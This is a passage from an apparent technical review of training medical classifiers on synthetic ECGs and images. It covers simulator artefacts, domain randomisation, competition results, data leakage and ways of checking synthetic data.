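AUPRC falls as a disease gets rarer, so the table alone doesn't show that the simulator imitates fibrillation much better than flutter. If the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, an AUPRC of 0.54 in the fibrillation test corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83, and the same AUROC in the flutter test would give an AUPRC of only about 0.07. It is more useful to compare classifiers tested on the same patients, and those trained on real ECGs score much higher for every abnormality.

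The scores for classifiers trained on real recordings may be somewhat too high, because Nonaka and Seita split the recordings at random and do not mention keeping each patient's recordings in the same set. Any overlap between training and test patients is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 0.96 and 0.11.

### Which cues the classifiers may have used

Nonaka and Seita did not test which features the classifiers relied on, so their results show a synthetic-to-real gap but not its cause. The simulator's rules suggest some possible causes.

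One explanation is that the simulator leaves out clinical features. Its rule for premature beats shrinks the P wave and widens the QRS complex but, as described, does not make the beat arrive early. Training on these beats therefore does not teach a classifier to use timing to recognize them.

Another is that the wide random settings make a clinical feature, the missing P wave, a less reliable sign of fibrillation. In normal synthetic ECGs, the height of the P wave has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so about one normal recording in 15 starts with a P wave between −0.05 and 0.05 high, which is almost invisible. The added oscillation, however, occurs in every fibrillation recording and in no normal one, so a network that minimises its errors on these data should rely on it more than on the missing P wave.

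The differences between network designs also suggest that the classifiers may have relied on an artefact in the synthetic ECGs. When trained on real ECGs, all ten networks had an AUPRC of 0.98 or 0.99 for fibrillation. When trained on synthetic ECGs, the four convolutional networks scored between 0.34 and 0.43, and the six designs that process the signal as a sequence scored between 0.52 and 0.79. Convolutional networks are good at detecting local shapes, such as the exact form of an artificial oscillation, while a recurrent network, which reads the signal in time order, may make more use of the heart rate. Nobody has checked whether this explains the gap. The pattern is weaker for premature beats, because one convolutional design, EfficientNet-B0, did as well as the sequence models.

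Results could vary widely between training runs, even with the same network design and the same simulation rules. Over five runs, the synthetic-only LSTM, a recurrent network, had a mean AUPRC of 0.59 for fibrillation with a standard deviation of 0.36, so some runs must have produced a useful classifier and others a very poor one. When the same design was trained on real ECGs, the standard deviation was only 0.005.

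### Training on real ECGs after simulation

Pre-training on synthetic ECGs and then fine-tuning on real ones gave much better results. Compared with training on real ECGs alone, average F1 rose by 33% for flutter, 31% for Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome and 5% for premature beats, and fell by 2% for fibrillation. The two abnormalities with the largest gains had the fewest real training cases, 35 for flutter and 44 for Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, compared with 659 for premature beats and 968 for fibrillation.

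For flutter, pre-training raised F1 mainly by moving patients to the correct side of the 0.5 threshold, which a developer might also have achieved by choosing a better threshold. Classifiers trained only on real ECGs already ranked nearly all the flutter patients above the healthy people, with an AUPRC of 0.96, but their F1 was 0.66. Pre-training raised AUPRC by only 4%.

For Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, AUPRC rose by 15% on average with pre-training, but the results varied by design. ResNet-50 improved from 0.32 to 0.68, while three others got worse. One of these was the LSTM, the best design when trained only on real ECGs, which fell from 0.77 to 0.63. With 15 test patients, such swings are unsurprising. The small loss for fibrillation comes mostly from one design, Mega, whose results varied widely between runs. Excluding Mega, the average AUPRC is 0.985 with pre-training and 0.987 without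 it.

Nonaka and Seita also reduced the number of abnormal real ECGs in steps, down to one, while keeping all the normal ones. The relative benefit of pre-training grew as real cases became scarcer, for all four abnormalities. This supports using simulation for rare diseases, though the same absolute gain is a larger percentage when the starting score is low. The study had no control networks pre-trained on synthetic ECGs without the simulated disease, so the benefit may come partly from learning what heartbeats look like in general.

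*Boosting the performance of a deep learning ECG classifier using an artificial model* (Sadiq, Perez-Alday and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study, included a comparison of that kind. The researchers wanted to detect post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from the ECG. Earlier research had linked PTSD to T-wave alternans, a slight change in the T wave on every second beat. The team simulated 180,000 ECGs, half of them with alternans, using wave shapes fitted to 47 healthy people. They then trained a network on combinations of three datasets: the simulated ECGs, more than 70,000 real ECGs with other diagnoses, and ECGs from 12 people with PTSD and 24 without.

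| Training data | AUROC for PTSD |
|---|---|
| Simulated ECGs only | 0.50 |
| Real ECGs with other diagnoses, then simulated | 0.63 |
| Real ECGs with other diagnoses, then PTSD data | 0.71 |
| Simulated ECGs, then PTSD data | 0.74 |
| All three in turn | 0.77 |

The network trained only on simulated ECGs had an AUROC of 1 on further simulated ones. On real ECGs from 36 people, it classified everyone as healthy, and its accuracy was 67% only because 24 of them were. An artefact of the generator could produce this result, or a weak link between alternans and PTSD. The simulated ECGs were labelled for alternans and the real ones for PTSD, so even a perfect alternans detector might have failed.

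Sadiq and colleagues conclude that the simulated data were the most important ingredient, but the study is too small to confirm this. With 12 cases and 24 controls, an AUROC of 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the last three rows of the table are statistically indistinguishable. The network that never trained on simulated ECGs could barely detect alternans in the simulated recordings (AUROC 0.60) but still reached 0.71 for PTSD, so it must have used something other than alternans in the ECG.

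### Randomising beyond realism

Simulated ECGs alone were enough for a simpler task. Kaisti, Laitala and Airola (2021), in *Training neural networks with synthetic electrocardiograms*, trained a recurrent network to find R waves, the tall spikes from which doctors measure heart rate. They used domain randomisation, drawing most of the simulator's settings at random for every training example. A number $C$ sets how widely the settings vary. At $C=0$ they stay fixed, at $C=1$ they roughly cover healthy people at rest, and at $C=3$ many of the signals are plainly unrealistic.

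A later version, Kaisti, Laitala and colleagues (2023), *Domain randomization using synthetic electrocardiograms for training neural networks*, gives the rule for widening a range. If a setting runs from $l$ to $h$ in healthy people, the new limits are

$$l'=l-wl,\qquad h'=h+wh,\qquad w=\frac{h-l}{h+l}\,(C-1)$$

which makes the range $C$ times as wide. The height of the T wave, for example, runs from 0.1 to 0.6 at $C=1$. At $C=3$, $w$ is 1.43 and the range becomes −0.04 to 1.46. Some T waves are then upside down and others are taller than any R wave, because the team kept the height of the R wave between 0.8 and 1.2.

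They tested the detectors on 229 real recordings from 25 people who were sitting, solving maths problems, walking, jogging or pedalling a hand bike. The figures below are from the 2021 version. AUROC measures how well the network separates moments that belong to an R wave from all others.

| Training data | AUROC on training data | AUROC on real recordings | F1 on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
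| Synthetic, $C=0$ | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.68 |
| Synthetic, $C=1$ | 0.999 | 0.927 | 0.76 |
| Synthetic, $C=2$ | 0.994 | 0.979 | 0.92 |
| Synthetic, $C=3$ | 0.976 | 0.985 | 0.97 |
| Real | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.94 |
| Real, with extra recorded noise | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.96 |

As the synthetic data became more varied, the detector did worse on it and better on real recordings. Realism was not enough, since settings that matched healthy people gave an F1 of only 0.76.

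The detector trained at $C=3$ also beat the ones trained on real ECGs, but those ECGs came from a different collection than the test recordings, so the result doesn't show that it would beat a detector trained on the best real data. It is also unclear which real data the team used. The 2021 version describes a collection of arrhythmia recordings from 47 people, and the 2023 version describes 18 recordings from people without significant arrhythmias, yet both report identical results for the real-trained detector on patients with atrial fibrillation. Kaisti and colleagues expect that larger and more varied real data would narrow the difference or reverse it.

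On those fibrillation patients, the detector trained on real recordings found 98.1% of the heartbeats, compared with 96.0% for the one trained on synthetic recordings. The synthetic-trained detector was unreliable when a QRS complex pointed downwards and had no clear R wave, a shape the simulator never produced. The test covered 30 recordings, and the team checked the detections by eye.

### Why randomisation worked for R waves

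Kaisti and colleagues varied one group of settings at a time to find out which mattered. With all settings fixed, F1 was 0.68. Varying only wave positions or only heart rate raised it to between 0.73 and 0.74, varying wave shapes raised it to 0.85, and varying the simulated noise raised it to 0.93.

They also added real noise, which other researchers had recorded with electrodes placed where they pick up no heartbeat. This raised F1 from 0.76 to 0.93 when the simulator's own settings varied little ($C=1$). At $C=3$ it made almost no difference (0.972 without and 0.973 with), so the success does not depend on having real noise.

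The best result, an F1 of 0.98, came from a simulator that drew only R waves, T waves and noise. Without T waves, the score fell to 0.87 because the network mistook patients' T waves for R waves. The simulator could therefore leave out parts of the heartbeat, as long as it included the feature a detector was most likely to confuse with an R wave.

When the team let the height and width of the R wave itself vary as much as those of a T wave at $C=3$, F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.74. A developer therefore has to know which feature defines the label and keep it stable while varying everything else. This is easy for an R wave but can be much harder for a disease, because the defining features are subtle, several conditions share them, and they vary between patients.

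R-wave detection is also less vulnerable to simulator artefacts than diagnosis is. The network labels every moment of a recording, so each synthetic recording provides examples of both R waves and other moments, with the same noise and faults. An artefact that runs through the whole recording therefore cannot help the network locate the R waves. In diagnosis, each recording has a single label, so the network can use any artefact that is more common in the recordings labelled as ill.

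Nonaka and Seita's simulator also produces waveforms outside the normal range, but wide variation alone was not enough to make their classifiers work on patients. Their settings varied the P wave, which is a clinical feature of fibrillation, and as far as their recipe specifies, the oscillation was always present in the ill class. To apply domain randomisation to fibrillation properly, a developer would have to keep P waves visible in normal recordings and add oscillations of many shapes to both classes. Nobody appears to have tried this on patients.

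### Detecting noisy recordings

Judging whether an ECG is clean enough to read is a task between finding R waves and diagnosing disease. Each stretch of signal has one label, as in diagnosis, but the label describes signal quality rather than the heart. Two studies reached different conclusions about using synthetic data for this task.

Rahman, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of synthetic noise signature and physiologic ECG signal*, trained noise detectors on synthetic or real ECGs and tested them on real ones. They report that performance was 50% lower with synthetic training, but also describe this as a 50% effect on the misclassification rate, which may not mean the same thing. If a detector trained on real ECGs is right 90% of the time, halving its accuracy would reduce it to 45%, while raising its error rate by half would reduce its accuracy only to 85%. Rahman and colleagues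 recommend training on real ECGs or adding more types of noise to the synthetic ones.

A change of data source does not always cause such a loss. *Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources* (2025) reports an average accuracy of over 90% for noise detectors in experiments across four data sets. The method relies on heart rate variation, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

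Vasankari (2024), in the master's thesis *ECG quality assessment using neural network trained on synthetic data*, had more success with synthetic training. The classifier grades two-second ECG strips as good if every wave is visible, moderate if the R waves are visible but the P or T waves are not, and poor if even the QRS complexes are uncertain. Vasankari trained one network on ordinary synthetic strips and another on a set that also included deliberately unrealistic ones, then tested both on real recordings. The second network did better, and performed about as well as a network trained on both real and synthetic strips.

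The ordinary version tended to grade a real strip as good when the P or T waves were missing but the signal between beats was smooth. Vasankari attributes this to the synthetic data, in which P and T waves disappeared only when noise covered them. The network could therefore grade the training strips by their noise, without checking for the waves. In real recordings, the waves can be missing from a clean signal, as the P wave is in atrial fibrillation. The version with unrealistic strips made this mistake much less often.

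This is the closest any of these ECG studies comes to identifying a shortcut created by a simulator. The only evidence is the pattern of errors, because Vasankari did not change the noise and the waves separately to see which one the network relied on. Vasankari also used real recordings to choose the network design and to pick the best version during training, so a developer without them might not do as well.

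### A biophysical simulator tested at two hospitals

Gillette and colleagues compared their simulated ECGs with patients' ECGs but did not train a classifier on them. Doste, Lozano and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on ECGs from another biophysical simulator in *Training machine learning models with synthetic data improves the prediction of ventricular origin*. Their patients had extra heartbeats that started near the outflow tracts, where blood leaves the ventricles. Doctors can treat the condition by destroying the tissue responsible. Before the procedure, they want to know whether that tissue is on the left or the right side, because the risks differ.

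The team built 16 heart models from patients' scans, started a beat at 12 sites in each, and calculated the ECG for 13 electrode arrangements. This gave $16\times12\times13=2{,}496$ simulated ECGs. They trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two groups, on the QRS complex alone. Its input was either ten voltage readings per lead or 356 measurements such as wave heights and areas. They tested it on 334 patients from Ningbo in China and 31 from Barcelona, and scored it by averaging its accuracies for left and right.

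| Training data | Input | Ningbo patients | Barcelona patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Voltages | 86% | 71% |
| Simulated | Measurements | 85% | 84% |
| Real, from the other hospital | Voltages | 84% | 57% |
| Real, from the other hospital | Measurements | 74% | 76% |

Classifiers trained on simulated ECGs beat those trained on real ECGs from the other hospital in all four comparisons. Training on real data from the same hospital is a stricter standard. When Doste and colleagues trained and tested within the Ningbo data by cross-validation, accuracy was 88% with voltages and 92% with measurements. The synthetic-to-real gap was therefore about 2 percentage points for voltages and 7 for measurements. The Barcelona group is too small for this comparison to be useful. The voltage results may be slightly too high, because the team evaluated all 4,095 possible combinations of leads on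 the test patients.

On simulated ECGs, accuracy was 96% with voltages and 97% with measurements, well above the results for patients. Keeping only the ten most informative measurements lowered accuracy on simulated ECGs from 97% to 82% but raised it on the Ningbo patients from 85% to 88%. Some of the discarded measurements may have captured details peculiar to the simulator. The same change lowered accuracy on the Barcelona patients from 84% to 77%, a difference of only a few patients.

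The design of the simulation probably contributed to the small gap. Every heart model supplied beats from both sides, with the same torso, electrode positions and numerical method. Only the starting site differed, so the classifier could not tell the sides apart by a simulator fault that affected all beats alike. In the simulated ECGs of Gillette and colleagues, by contrast, some atrial diseases have their own numerical method. The task was also narrow, because all the patients already had the arrhythmia and the classifier had to choose between two origins rather than recognise a disease among healthy people.

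The classifier still mistook some left-sided beats in the Barcelona group for right-sided ones. Doste and colleagues attribute these errors to variation in those patients that their simulations did not reproduce. They used a single torso shape for all 16 hearts and left out individual differences in the heart's fast-conducting fibres.

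## Open competitions and outside datasets: synthetic images against real scans

Most of the teams described so far chose their own test patients, and some also used real recordings to pick the best version of a classifier. In an open competition, the organisers keep the test data secret, run each team's program on the data and publish the scores. A 2024 competition did this for programs that read ECGs on paper. The teams trained these programs largely on synthetic images.

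### Synthetic pictures of real heartbeats

Many hospitals still print ECGs, and archives hold large numbers of old ones only on paper. Most diagnostic programs need the digital signal, so researchers want software to recover the signal from a picture (digitisation) or diagnose directly from the picture. Few collections pair pictures of paper ECGs with the original signals, so developers draw digital ECGs on synthetic graph paper and add synthetic creases and shadows.

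Each image is a program's drawing of a real patient's heartbeat, labelled with that patient's diagnosis. The program follows the same rules whatever the diagnosis, so its artefacts should be no more common in ill cases than in healthy ones, and of little use to a classifier for guessing the diagnosis. The greater danger is that real scans and photographs vary in ways the program does not imitate.

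### The 2024 PhysioNet Challenge

*Digitization and Classification of ECG Images*, by Reyna, Deepanshi and colleagues, describes the competition, which they organised for PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings. They gave teams the PTB-XL dataset and ECG-Image-Kit, a program that makes images of paper ECGs and adds wrinkles, creases, shadows, rotations and handwriting. Teams could also use other data.

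For the hidden test, the organisers printed 1,977 ECGs from PTB-XL and Emory University Hospital, then scanned or photographed the prints. They stained some of the paper and let some deteriorate, and they also photographed ECGs shown on a computer monitor. This produced 35,595 images, about 18 per ECG. Sixty-two teams took part.

The organisers scored digitisation by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), measured in decibels:

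$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_t y_t^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}$$

Here $y_t$ is the true signal at time $t$ and $\hat y_t$ is the recovered signal, after a small shift to line them up. A program that returns a flat line at zero makes an error as large as the signal, so it scores 0 dB. At 10 dB, the error has a tenth of the signal's power. For diagnosis, the score was the average F1 over 11 labels, such as "normal" and "old myocardial infarction".

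The table shows how the two best digitisation teams, SignalSavants and BAPORlab, and the best classification team, AIMED, scored on each type of image. PhysioNet published the digitisation scores. The classification F1 scores come from AIMED's own paper, *Image-Based Electrocardiogram Classification Using Pre-trained ConvNext* (Dias, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024).

| Hidden images | SignalSavants, SNR (dB) | BAPORlab, SNR (dB) | AIMED, F1 |
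|---|---|---|---|
| Colour scans, clean paper | 4.9 | 6.2 | 0.83 |
| Black-and-white scans, clean paper | 3.5 | 4.7 | 0.80 |
| Colour scans, deteriorated paper | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Black-and-white scans, deteriorated paper | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.78 |
| Phone photos, clean paper | −1.1 | −0.3 | 0.64 |
| Phone photos, stained paper | −0.7 | −1.1 | 0.64 |
| Phone photos, deteriorated paper | −1.3 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
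| Photos of a monitor | −1.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 |

The winning digitiser did worse on phone photos than a flat line would have. Damaged paper also ruined digitisation, but it hardly affected AIMED's classifier, whose performance fell much more when a phone replaced the scanner. Each type of image shows largely the same ECGs with the same diagnoses, so the classifier's drop on phone photos must come from the images themselves.

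Several causes remain possible, because a phone photo differs from a scan in lighting, angle, focus and background. Dias and colleagues also shrank every image to 384 pixels square, so some waves may have been too small to make out when the paper filled only part of the photo. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic training, because the team pre-trained its network on both synthetic images and almost 119,000 real ECG images from its own hospital, then fine-tuned it on synthetic images of PTB-XL recordings.

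SignalSavants won with a leaderboard score of 12.15 dB, far above any of its scores by image type in the table. Image type cannot explain the difference, because the leaderboard also used colour and black-and-white scans of clean paper. According to PhysioNet's *Results for the 2024 Challenge*, the scores by image type come from models that the organisers retrained after the competition. Each team could submit up to ten entries in the official phase, and the leaderboard recorded its highest score (PhysioNet, 2024). BAPORlab's average on clean scans was very close to its leaderboard score of 5.49 dB, so something probably went wrong when the organisers retrained SignalSavants' model.

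### One team's own score and its hidden score

In *Digital Signal and Image-based ECG Classification*, Antoni, Bruoth and colleagues drew 20 synthetic pictures of each of 123,738 ECGs from six collections and trained a classifier on the pictures. Its average F1 was 0.85 on synthetic pictures of ECGs held out from training, but only 0.645 on the hidden test scans, which put the team fourth of 16.

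The team mainly blames the labels. The organisers had not defined the 11 diagnoses exactly, so the team had to match them to the codes used in each collection. Its own test was also easier in one respect, because it left out uncertain diagnoses, such as an old infarction that the PTB-XL annotations rated at 50% or less. In addition, 85% of its ECGs came from other collections, whereas the leaderboard scans came from PTB-XL. These differences are unrelated to the use of synthetic images.

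The pictures seem to have mattered too. The classifier did significantly worse on black-and-white scans, even though removing the colour from a scan does not change the diagnosis. The synthetic pictures may also have been too easy to read, since drawing the ECGs on synthetic paper, with all the added distortions, barely lowered the score. The network trained on pictures scored 0.850, against 0.852 for another that Antoni and colleagues trained on the digital signals themselves.

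The team's own test could not have revealed the loss on real scans, because the same program had generated the training and test images. PhysioNet told teams it would not accept papers that presented such "local" scores as the final measure of performance. But Antoni and colleagues could not use the hidden test to find out why their classifier did worse, because the organisers kept the images secret. To find the cue the classifier relied on, they would have needed to change one property of an image at a time and see whether the diagnosis changed.

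A hidden test can also be too easy. AIMED's classifier had an average F1 of 0.698 in the team's own cross-validation and 0.817 on the hidden scans. Dias and colleagues suggest that the hidden set happened to suit their model. Alternatively, the model may already have been trained on the same ECGs. The organisers had said on PhysioNet's competition page, *Digitization and Classification of ECG Images*, that the hidden data would come from additional databases, but the published scores are for scans of PTB-XL ECGs. Teams could train on all of PTB-XL, including the diagnoses, so the new scans apparently showed heartbeats that were already in the training data.

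If so, the hidden scores for diagnosis may understate how much performance falls on new patients. The same would apply to Antoni and colleagues, whose score fell by 0.2 even though they trained on most of PTB-XL.

### A digitiser developed on synthetic images

Training on synthetic pictures can work well for digitisation. *Digitizing Paper ECGs at Scale* (Stenhede, Bjørnstad and Ranjbar, 2025) describes Open ECG Digitizer, a program developed using only synthetic data. A neural network labels each pixel as trace, gridline, text or background, and further steps straighten the page and turn the trace into a signal. As with finding R waves, the network cannot use a mark that runs through the whole image to work out which pixels belong to the trace.

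They tested the program on 266 patients' ECGs from their own hospital in Norway and on the Challenge's hidden images.

| Images | Norwegian hospital, SNR (dB) | Challenge, SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of clean paper (colour, for the Challenge) | 19.7 | 7.3 |
| Phone photos | 10.5 and 12.2 (two phones) | 1.1 to 2.0 |

The program beat every ranked Challenge team on every type of image. Its error on clean scans was still about 18% of the signal's power in the Challenge, compared with about 1% in Norway. Both sets of scans are real, so this difference is not a synthetic-to-real gap. Stenhede and colleagues point out that the Norwegian hospital prints ECGs at twice the paper speed, which preserves more detail.

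They also found that low scores usually came from slight timing errors rather than misshapen waves. Timing errors lower SNR sharply, because an R wave drawn a little too early creates one large error where the spike is drawn and another where it should be. Reyna and colleagues have similar doubts about SNR, since some teams with negative SNR diagnosed ECGs almost as well as the best teams.

### Clean images and imperfect ones

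Teams in the Challenge moved from synthetic images to real ones. In *GenECG*, Bodagh, Tun and colleagues (2025) tested how a program built for clean images performs on imperfect ones. They used 3D graphics software to turn every ECG in PTB-XL into a synthetic photograph, laying it on a virtual desk, varying the camera and lighting, and roughening the paper. They also kept a clean image of each ECG.

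ECG-Dx, an existing program that reads ECG images, identified the abnormality in 51 of 75 abnormal ECGs (68%) when the images were clean, but in only 29 (39%) when imperfections were added. Because the ECGs were the same, the imperfections must have caused the drop. All 75 ECGs were abnormal, so the test does not show whether imperfections also cause false alarms.

The team then trained a network to separate normal from abnormal ECGs, using 1,082 clean images from a public collection of real ECGs. Its AUROC was 0.956 on 400 other images from that collection and 0.592 on 43 imperfect GenECG images. With so few GenECG images, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 0.42 to 0.76, so the network may have done no better than chance or may have kept a fair amount of its ability. These 43 ECGs also came from a different collection, with different labels, so the imperfections may not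 account for the whole drop.

The imperfections in both tests were synthetic, so neither drop measures performance on real photographs. To measure that, Bodagh and colleagues collected 79 real ECG images with imperfections from a teaching website and Google searches. The network's AUROC on these images was 0.647. After fine-tuning on 172 GenECG images, it rose to 0.821, while AUROC on the 400 clean images fell from 0.956 to 0.896.

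The improvement on real images could come from the imperfections in the 172 fine-tuning images or from training on more ECGs. Fine-tuning another copy of the network on clean versions of the same images would have separated the two effects. Images from teaching sites may also show clearer examples of disease than images from a clinic.

### A hidden test made of synthetic images

The British Heart Foundation's 2024 competition used synthetic GenECG images for training, validation and the hidden test. *A Deep Learning Pipeline Using Synthetic Data* (Wang, Nadarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, a framework for diagnosing five heart conditions from photographs of paper ECGs. Its classifier had an AUROC of 0.968 on the hidden test. Although the test images were kept secret, they were also synthetic, so the score measures how well the classifier reads new GenECG images, not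 real photographs.

Several of the team's design choices may therefore suit the generator's images better than real photographs. Cropping the images to the ECG paper raised AUROC on the hidden images from 0.753 to 0.868. Correcting the camera angle as well lowered it to 0.834, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the correction distorted the grid in the synthetic images. The same correction might well help with real photographs.

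They also tested whether synthetic images helped in an early stage of training, before the network learned from the competition's images. When that stage used only real ECG images, AUROC was 0.868 on the validation images and 0.873 on the hidden ones. Adding synthetic images showed no clear benefit, as AUROC rose to 0.875 on the validation images but fell to 0.868 on the hidden ones.

The final classifier scored 0.968 when the synthetic images for this early stage came from PTB-XL and 0.943 when they came from a separate Brazilian collection. The competition's images also came from PTB-XL, so Wang and colleagues warn that test data may have leaked into training and inflated the higher score.

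### A general-purpose image generator

Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, tested fully synthetic images, including the anatomy. They used Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, to create pictures of healthy and ill patients. For each disease, they generated 300 images, trained a classifier on 220 of them, and tested it on outside datasets of real images. The table gives AUROC.

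| Real test images | Trained on synthetic images | Trained on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, X-rays including children's | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| Pneumonia, X-rays from a 2018 competition | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Kidney stones, CT scans | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Retinal detachment, public collection | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Retinal detachment, private collection | 0.663 | 0.628 |

For pneumonia, the classifier trained on synthetic images scored lower than the one trained on real images on both collections. The differences were not statistically significant, but that does not show the two are equivalent. Peng and colleagues say they did not design the study to show that synthetic images are as good as real ones. Both classifiers were also trained on the same number of images, although a developer with access to real X-rays could usually use far more.

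The synthetic-trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.994 on held-out synthetic X-rays, so the team's internal test indicated almost nothing about its performance on patients. The classifiers also differed in the accuracy of their probabilities, which AUROC does not measure. On the 2018 competition's X-rays, the real-trained classifier's probabilities were generally closer to the true risk than the synthetic-trained classifier's.

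The pneumonia results depended on cropping the synthetic images. Nano Banana puts a watermark on every picture, and most of its chest X-rays showed too much of the body below the chest. The team cut off the bottom 30% of each X-ray, which removed both faults. Without cropping, AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.643 on the collection that includes children, but only from 0.877 to 0.865 on the other.

The faulty images clearly made a worse training set, but the cause could be the watermark, the extra anatomy or both. Because the watermark is on every image, it cannot by itself distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. The extra anatomy below the chest could reveal which patients were ill if Nano Banana drew it differently for those with pneumonia, but the team did not test this. For retinal photographs, where the watermark lies outside the image of the eye, cropping made no significant difference.

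The private retinal collection had 141 images, 30 of them with a detachment. The synthetic-trained classifier scored 0.963 on the public collection but 0.663 on this one. VisionFM, a comparison classifier trained on real eye images, fell just as far, so the drop probably reflects harder private images rather than a failure of synthetic training. The public score may also be too high. Peng and colleagues warn that Nano Banana's developers may have trained it on public medical images. If so, its synthetic eyes could be partly based on the collection used for the test.

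## Testing the synthetic data: expert judgement, similarity scores and origin classifiers

Teams discovered most of the failures described so far only after training a classifier and testing it on patients. A developer can also check the synthetic recordings before training. Most such checks measure how closely the recordings resemble real ones, not whether a classifier can learn to detect a disease from them.

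### Blinded tests with experts

Brugada syndrome is an inherited condition that can cause sudden death and often shows a distinctive pattern on the ECG. In *Synthetic electrocardiograms for Brugada syndrome*, Zanchi, Monachino and colleagues (2025) asked seven cardiologists who specialise in the syndrome to sort 2,244 ECGs into real and synthetic. Half were synthetic, generated by a Pulse2Pulse GAN trained on recordings from 21 patients. The cardiologists did not know the proportion, and they did the task twice, at least two hours apart.

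| Round | Real ECGs judged real | Synthetic ECGs judged real | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 78% | 40% |
| Second | 58% | 74% | 42% |

The seven cardiologists averaged 40% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, because they accepted synthetic ECGs as real more often than they accepted real ones. This result is still compatible with guessing. Accuracy varied widely between cardiologists, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points in the first round, so the average of seven scores has a standard error of about 7 points. If the cardiologists did have a stable tendency to prefer synthetic ECGs, reversing their answers would give an accuracy of about 60%, and the two kinds of ECG would be distinguishable.

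In a much smaller test of SSSD-ECG, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff showed one cardiologist 22 pairs of ECGs, each with one real and one synthetic. The cardiologist labelled 5 of the 22 synthetic ECGs as synthetic, and 5 of the 22 real ones. With so few recordings, the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points. The cardiologist also judged whether each ECG fitted its stated diagnosis, and agreed for 15 of the synthetic ECGs but only 10 of the real ones. This may mean the synthetic ECGs are accurate, as the researchers conclude, or that they are more typical than real patients' ECGs. Classifiers trained on SSSD-ECG output still did worse on patients than classifiers trained on real ECGs.

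Experts can often recognise synthetic images. In *Eyes Tell the Truth*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed sixteen radiologists 30 real chest X-rays mixed with 30 from a diffusion model. Another radiologist had already removed synthetic images with obvious faults. On average, the sixteen correctly identified 86% of the real images and 74% of the synthetic ones. Pooling their votes raised accuracy to 96.7% (58 of 60 images), so a test with one expert can badly underestimate how distinguishable the images are. In an earlier session, before the radiologists knew that any images were synthetic, their diagnoses had matched the written reports for 59% of the synthetic X-rays and 55% of the real ones. The synthetic images apparently showed disease about as well as the real ones did, even though radiologists could usually tell them apart.

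### What a network can detect and a cardiologist cannot

The Brugada specialists saw the ECGs at the standard scale of 10 millimetres per millivolt. At that scale, a ripple of 0.002 millivolts is a fiftieth of a millimetre high, far too small to see. A network receives the voltages as numbers and can combine evidence from the whole recording.

Suppose the ripple has the same shape and phase in every synthetic recording, as the noise from transposed convolution can. Let $r$ be its typical (root-mean-square) height, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the other noise, and $n$ the number of points in the recording. If the noise is independent from point to point, comparing each recording with the known ripple separates recordings that have it from those that do not by

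$$d=\frac{r\sqrt n}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations. Ten seconds of signal at 1,000 points per second gives $n=10{,}000$. With $r=0.002$ and $\sigma=0.05$ millivolts, $d$ is 4, and a threshold halfway between the two groups classifies $\Phi(2)$, or 98%, of recordings correctly. Noise in real ECGs is not independent from point to point, so the exact figure would differ, but a ripple 25 times smaller than the noise can clearly be enough.

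Cardiologists miss other artefacts because finding them takes arithmetic that nobody does by eye. In a real ECG, lead III equals lead II minus lead I, apart from rounding. A generator that produces all 12 leads separately will usually violate this rule slightly, which a developer can detect with one subtraction. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff avoided the problem by generating eight leads and calculating the other four.

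An expert who sees one recording at a time also cannot tell that a generator covers too little of the variety among patients. Expert review is more useful for finding obvious faults and recordings labelled with the wrong diagnosis.

### Similarity scores

A similarity score compares a whole set of synthetic recordings with a whole set of real ones. *SynthVal* (2026), a software package for medical images, uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then measures the distance between the two sets of lists. One of the distances it offers, the Fréchet distance, is

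$$d^2=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_s\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are the averages of the real and synthetic lists, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_s$ describe how the numbers in each set vary together, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If each recording has only one number, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_s)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_s)^2$, the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

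Such a score can miss a serious fault in a few recordings. Suppose the number has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real recordings, and the generator matches this except in 1% of its output, where the number is 5 too high. The score is only 0.016, whereas shifting the number by a barely noticeable 0.5 in every synthetic recording would give 0.25.

Deshpande, Lago and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-based method for detecting network-induced shape artifacts in synthetic images*, therefore check each synthetic mammogram separately for impossible outlines. A longer preprint from the same team at the US Food and Drug Administration, *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), explains the method. A program traces the edge of the breast, measures how sharply the edge turns at each point, and summarises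 how often turns of each sharpness occur. The nipple, for example, should produce one sharp turn, so several sharp turns suggest an artefact.

An algorithm called an isolation forest learns the normal pattern from patients' mammograms. It repeatedly splits the data at random until each image is separated from the rest. Unusual images take fewer splits to separate, so the number of splits serves as an anomaly score.

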